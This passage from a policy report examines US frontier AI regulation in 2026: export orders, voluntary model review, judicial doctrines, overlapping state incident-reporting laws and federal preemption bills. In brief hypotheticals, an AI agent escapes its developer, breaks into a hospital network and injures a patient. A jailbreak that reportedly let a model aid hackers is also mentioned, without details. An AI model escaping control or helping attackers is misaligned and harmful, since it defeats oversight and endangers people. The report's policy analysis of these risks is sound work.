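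The government's concern may still have been justified. The details of the jailbreak are not public, and an official who believed that a model was helping foreign hackers had few other ways to stop it quickly. But export law is poorly suited to this danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model. The law would also do little about a model that escaped from an American developer's laboratory if no foreigner was involved.

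Anthropic said it supports a government power to block unsafe models through a fair, transparent process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act would provide at least some of that process by requiring written findings, time limits and a hearing for emergency orders. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a wider range of responses. A developer might have to patch a narrow jailbreak and monitor its use, while only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. That range seems better suited to a disputed flaw than a choice between ignoring it and shutting off a model worldwide.

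### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to be covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

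The order does not provide for safety plans or penalties. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part, and that the order relies on existing funds. The order also focuses on cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for review.

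The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source saying the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Developers had reason to doubt that cooperation was optional. On June 26, two weeks after Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration agreed. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that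 the framework is voluntary in name only.

That criticism is largely right about the biggest developers, although no company needs a formal licence. In some respects, an informal system may be worse for them than an official one. Developers cannot show that they meet criteria they are unable to read, and the order gives them no enforceable rights in court. The government can also demand different things of different companies without explaining why. The main advantage of the informal system is that officials got to examine new models within months, while Congress was still debating bills.

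### What courts will allow

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it consistently for a long time. Commerce's published opinions on cloud software would therefore hurt it in a case about Fable 5, because they support the other side.

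Under the major questions doctrine, the Court also wants clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. It used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In February 2026 it struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

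A frontier model licensing system based on export law would face the same objection. Rasser recounts that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, raised it in a lawsuit against the June order. The government could answer that courts usually give the president more freedom on national security, but it had also defended the tariffs as a response to foreign threats. A one-off letter about a specific danger would be easier to defend than a permanent licensing system.

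These doctrines help a company only if it can get a court to hear its case. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Lawsuits also take time. Legion sued on June 23 and Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was legal.

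The FTC would face much less legal risk in a case about a false safety plan, because its statute has prohibited deceptive practices since 1938. The Defense Production Act's broad wording would help the government defend a request for information, but not a rule about which safeguards a developer must use.

Congress can avoid most of these problems by mentioning AI models in a statute and specifying what the agency may do about them. *Loper Bright* still lets Congress give an agency discretion, for example to define a technical term. The FRONTIER Act does this by directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety plans. A developer could still challenge a particular requirement, but it would struggle to argue that the office had no authority to set any.

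### When an agency's duties conflict

Even a clear statute can give a duty to an agency that has reasons to neglect it. The best-known example is the old offshore regulator, which collected oil revenue while approving spill plans. Commerce has a similar conflict over AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, and less than a year later the department cut off all foreign users' access to two leading American models.

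The June order is weak evidence that Commerce can be tough on the industry it promotes. It was tough on only one company, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and it followed a warning from another company with its own commercial interests. An agency that promotes an industry can favour some companies or be too lenient with all of them. Published criteria would make both problems easier to detect.

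The NSA has a different conflict of interest. It protects government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model good at finding software flaws is useful for both. Under Executive Order 14409, it decides which models the government should examine before release. It might therefore value early access to a dangerous model more than a delay in its release, or want to keep secret a flaw that the developer should fix.

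Changing an agency's official purpose is not enough to solve such a conflict. In 1996, after a fatal airline crash, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation. Yet a House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, found that the agency's managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Managers who work closely with a few powerful companies can come to share those companies' priorities even when the law does not require them to promote the industry.

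Separate divisions can help, and Commerce already has them. CAISI tests models, while the export control bureau decides who may receive them. But when members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the risk from Fable 5 itself, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department. Separation protects the testers from pressure only if they record their findings and the person who issues an order must respond to those findings. The law could require CAISI to write an assessment before or soon after each emergency order and send it to Congress.

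A new duty also competes with old ones for staff and money. The export control bureau already has to watch chips, weapons parts and much else. S&P Global reports a CSIS finding that, as of July 2026, the bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. If the same investigators also had to handle AI, each urgent case involving a model would take them away from chip smuggling.

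Rasser reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. Rasser would give CAISI protected funding and leaders with fixed terms. Protected funding is now the more useful of the two, because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision makes it hard for Congress to stop a president from dismissing an agency's head.

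Emergency offices have no AI industry to promote, but they already have too many other duties. The Federal Emergency Management Agency shows the danger of competing priorities. In 2003 it joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which put much of its preparedness money into preparing for terrorism. The agency responded so poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that Congress changed its legal status the next year. The agency stayed in the department as a distinct body, and the law limits the secretary's power to reduce its functions or divert its resources.

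California could protect its AI specialists in a similar way, by forbidding the emergency office to spend the budget of AB 1's proposed Frontier AI Preparedness Center on other work. The office would still need to borrow the centre's staff in a major earthquake, so limiting transfers to perhaps 30 days, and keeping enough people at the centre to answer an urgent report, would be more practical than banning transfers completely.

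This protection may leave some specialists with little to do in a month without incidents while colleagues elsewhere in the office are overworked. The specialists could use that time to compare developers' safety plans and run exercises.

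## When several bodies have a claim: overlap, coordination and federal preemption

Mandates overlap when two or more public bodies have power over the same conduct. For example, California, New York and Illinois all require a report if a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone. A gap is conduct that no public body has power over. None of the three states requires a report if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt.

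Mandates contradict each other when a developer cannot obey one body without disobeying another. This nearly happened in 2026. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to two models without a licence. In August the European Commission gained the power to demand a model's weights for testing. Commerce had lifted its order a month earlier, but a similar order today could force a developer to choose between breaking American export law and risking a European fine.

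### Why a second regulator can help or hurt

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), argue that Congress often gives related powers to several agencies, and that merging them is frequently impossible or unwise. Agencies that seem to duplicate each other usually bring different skills and priorities. Freeman and Rossi therefore prefer to make agencies coordinate, which keeps the benefit of a second opinion and reduces the drawbacks of overlap.

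The benefit of overlap depends on how hard each regulator works. Suppose a single regulator has a 50% chance of noticing a false statement in a safety plan. Three such regulators, working independently, would notice it 87.5% of the time. But if each relaxed because the others were watching, and its chance fell to 20%, the three would notice it only 49% of the time, slightly less often than the single regulator.

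Three states' reviews of a plan are not fully independent, because all three read the same published version. An additional regulator helps most when it has its own source of information, as the Commission does when it tests a model. Three federal agencies had some claim to regulate the fertiliser depot that exploded in Texas in 2013, but none prevented the explosion.

Several regulators can also issue conflicting orders. After a model escapes, an emergency office might tell the developer to wipe the affected servers immediately, while a prosecutor orders it to preserve them as evidence. The developer's staff would have to resolve the conflict when they should be containing the model.

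### One incident, several reports

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, a developer learns that one of its AI agents has escaped, broken into a hospital's network and injured a patient. The developer sells the agent's underlying model in the EU and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Under current law, it would have to report the incident to five public bodies, and perhaps to the police.

| Recipient | Due by |
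|---|---|
| Police or another appropriate authority, if lives are still at risk | March 2 |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | March 4 |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | March 4 |
| EU AI Office | March 6, or March 3 if the hospital suffers serious and irreversible disruption |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | March 16 |

The American reports would be nearly identical. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerning transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Reports under the EU's Code would cover much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

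The direct cost is small. If a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour spent ten hours adapting the report for each recipient after the first, the four extra reports would cost $40,000. Even 50 state reports would cost about half a million dollars, or 0.1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold.

The more serious problem is that reporting takes engineers' attention away from the incident. In the first three days, the engineers who have to stop it are also the ones who can explain it to lawyers. A developer may also tell New York something on day three that it knows is wrong by day 15, when California's report is due, and it will worry that a prosecutor will compare the two reports.

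Duplicate paperwork is therefore a weak reason to abolish state laws. A stronger reason would be that states require different conduct. If California placed its own evaluators inside a company, Illinois required a private audit and New York set minimum standards for safety plans, the developer might have to run three sets of tests on one model. AB 1 would move California in that direction.

### Accepting a federal report instead

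SB 53 lets developers avoid duplicate incident reports. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as complying with the state's reporting section as long as it does. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53, so the Attorney General can still sue. New York's amended act has a similar clause for its new office.

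The clause covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish a safety plan that satisfies California. It also applies only to federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not count. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier AI reporting law for either state to recognise.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably qualify as equivalent under California's current law, because they cover more incidents and set a shorter deadline. If AB 1 cut California's deadline to 24 hours, the federal 72-hour deadline might no longer be equivalent.

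The main drawback is that the federal rule need not require a report to California. The state's emergency office could learn about an escaped model in California after an official in Washington does. But the office can choose whether to recognise a federal rule, so it could first insist that the federal body forward reports within hours.

### Tools for coordination

A shared portal is the easiest improvement because the three states could build one without Congress. State financial regulators have run a shared licensing system since 2008. A similar portal for AI developers could include every question that any state requires, apply the earliest deadline and send each state its copy. The states would not need identical definitions, since the developer could mark the laws it thinks apply.

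Naming a lead agency would reduce the danger of conflicting orders. The states could agree that the emergency office where the developer is based speaks for all of them during an incident. For most frontier developers that would be California's. The EU uses a lead authority for data protection cases that cross borders, and critics complain that Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, has been slow. A lead agency for AI should therefore have a short deadline, after which the others can act.

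Agencies often coordinate through written agreements to share information. Freeman and Rossi point out that these agreements are flexible but courts rarely enforce them. The agencies also need legal permission to share. SB 53 lets the emergency office pass incident reports to the federal government and other parts of California's government, but does not clearly let it share them with agencies in other states. The legislature should settle that question before an urgent case arises.

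Joint decisions work well for slower tasks, such as writing a common test standard, but they are dangerous in an emergency. They can also weaken enforcement. When two American bank regulators disagreed about Goldman Sachs, for example, neither could impose a sanction alone.

Regulators can also give a company credit for penalties it has already paid. Since 2018, the US Justice Department has told its lawyers to consider the penalties other authorities are imposing for the same misconduct. Credit would be premature for the state AI laws, because California and New York can each fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, and the two fines together are far below the $100 million needed to deter the hypothetical early release. Credit would make more sense if Congress added daily fines of $1 million.

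### The record of cyber incident reporting

Agencies find it hard to agree on common definitions once they have written their own. In a 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. A listed company has four business days, and a hospital can have up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient data.

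Some of these differences are justified, because a bank regulator wants to stop a panic while an investor wants to know whether the shares are worth less. The department proposed a model definition, a common form and a common timetable, but adopting them everywhere would have required changes to agencies' statutes.

Frontier AI starts from a better position because New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. The definitions will no longer match if California alone adopts AB 1. The definition needs changing, so it would be best for the three states to change it together.

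### The campaign against state AI laws

Preemption is a blunter way to deal with overlap. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't.

Congress has considered restricting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the vote followed weeks of intense debate, and that the question of who should govern AI had recently become a practical one for policymakers.

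President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and he asked for a draft federal law to override state laws that conflict with his policy.

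An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to strike it down. The order suggests arguing that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

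A free speech argument looks more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar content. The federal government could argue that a compulsory safety plan also forces a company to speak. California would answer that a plan describes how a company manages a dangerous product, which is much closer to an ordinary safety disclosure than to an opinion about hate speech. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026, and the acts in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on January 1.

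The White House has since called for Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security implications. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and would still decide where data centres go and how they use AI themselves.

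### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have restricted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". In exchange, the draft would have introduced federal duties on developers for transparency and incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

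The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the core of that draft in July, names no state law. Section 9 of the U.S. House text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting to government. The limit has no expiry date.

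The word "new" is ambiguous, which is a serious drafting problem. It could cover only obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, in which case SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois would survive but AB 1's embedded evaluators would not. It could also cover any obligation that goes beyond the federal act, whenever the state created it. The ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, supports this broader reading. So does the sponsors' stated aim. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

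Courts once assumed that Congress did not mean to override state safety laws unless it clearly said so. In 2016 the Supreme Court said it would not apply this assumption to a statute with an express preemption clause, and would look to the clause's wording instead. The wording here is unclear, so developers and states could litigate the meaning of one adjective for years.

Even on the broader reading, section 9 would leave the states some power. It does not mention whistleblowers, so SB 53's protections for employees would probably survive. It restricts state rules about disclosing a safety plan, but arguably not rules that require developers to follow one. A state order to suspend a dangerous model does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. Under the bill, federal officials could suspend a model only through the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders, but that clause does not mention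 states. A developer would still argue that a California suspension conflicted with the federal system.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably continue, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, and the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. But if the bill preempted SB 53, California could less easily cite a breach of it as an unlawful business practice.

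### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's position on preemption became controversial in October 2026. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would override some state laws.

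Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

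Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove the danger to a court before it could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's version would protect developers better against a mistaken or political order, and it is understandable that the company wants this after its experience in June. But a judge might need days to understand the evidence, even if the model was already attacking hospitals.

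Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim also fears that passing the bill would prevent stronger rules later. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive.

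Anthropic first defended the draft as sensible policies it had advocated since June. It then said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording. On December 7 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some congressional offices had asked for the text and the team had gone beyond its intended task. Amodei also admitted he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

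The June statement and the October draft are consistent only if the draft counts as rigorous. Critics who say it doesn't have the better case, because the draft would give up existing state powers in return for unlicensed evaluators and a federal power that is slow to use.

### Bills that would keep stronger state laws

Two proposals released on November 19, 2026, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would instead leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act's Democratic co-author calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and co-author, said the bill left room for her state and others to set safeguards, so support for state authority comes from both parties.

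| Proposal | Effect on state frontier AI laws |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Restricts them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Bars "new substantive obligations" in three areas, with no expiry date |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Overrides some; Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording |
| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 revision) | Keeps stronger state laws |
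| SAFE AI Act (November 2026 outline) | Keeps stronger state laws |

Congress had enacted none of these by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive, although a federal standard is possible. A bill that let states set stricter rules would need the signature of a president who wants to override state laws, while a bill that barred stricter state rules would need votes from Democrats, who have little reason to support it. The state laws will probably remain unless the two sides agree to trade preemption for strong federal duties.

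### One national rule or several

One argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for people who cannot vote in its elections. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to judge some of the worst dangers, and it conducts foreign policy. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said that the bill would provide clear and uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

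A national rule would also spare small states the cost of building their own expertise. Three states are already competing with developers and with each other for the same few specialists.

Supporters of state authority can point out that three states have legislated and one has sued a developer, while Congress has passed nothing. States can also test different designs, such as New York's fee and Illinois's audits, before Congress chooses one for the whole country.

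The best argument for keeping state enforcers is that a single federal regulator would be a single point of failure. A president can now dismiss almost any federal official who refuses to be lenient with a favoured company, but has no such power over California's Attorney General. That alone would justify some duplicate paperwork.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Uniform definitions, forms and test methods would save developers trouble without making anyone less safe. A single national decision about whether to enforce the law is much more dangerous. Congress could set national technical standards and still let state attorneys general enforce them in full without federal permission.

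### When state enforcement could end too early

The timing of preemption matters as much as its scope. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, its limit on state laws would apply that day, because Section 9 has no delayed start, but most federal duties would begin later.

| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Limits on state laws; federal emergency orders; transparency reports for newly released models |
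| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for federal incident channels and for rules on safety plans and verifiers |
| March 1, 2028 | Safety plans, yearly audits and disclosure statements for existing large developers |
| One year after the first verifier with capacity gets a licence | Verification of the very largest developers |

If section 9 displaced existing state duties, a developer whose model escaped in May 2027 would not have to report the escape to anyone, except to the police if lives were at risk. For a year, no government could require a large developer to publish a safety plan. Companies would probably leave their old plans online, but whether California could still punish a breach would depend on how a court read the section.

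These are best-case dates, and new offices often miss their deadlines. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an established body, is more than a year late with its incident reporting rule. The July bill also gives its new office no budget. The necessary methods may not be ready either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint from OpenAI because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would face a similar problem.

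State attorneys general might not be able to fill the gap by enforcing the federal act. They would have to opt in under rules that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. A state could argue that it can opt in without the rules, but an Under Secretary who wanted to keep states out could delay their enforcement by not writing any.

On the narrower reading of "new", existing state laws would continue and the gap would disappear. Developers would have to report to the federal government as well as to the three states, which is the opposite of what the sponsors promised.

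A federal floor avoids the problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the state laws would still apply in the meantime.

If Congress prefers a ceiling, workplace safety law is a better model than section 9. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets states regulate any hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. An AI law could similarly end state reporting duties only when the federal channel opens, and state rules on safety plans only when federal ones apply. Developers might object to spending longer under two systems, but the prospect of doing so would give them a reason to lobby for a federal office with enough money and staff to start on time.
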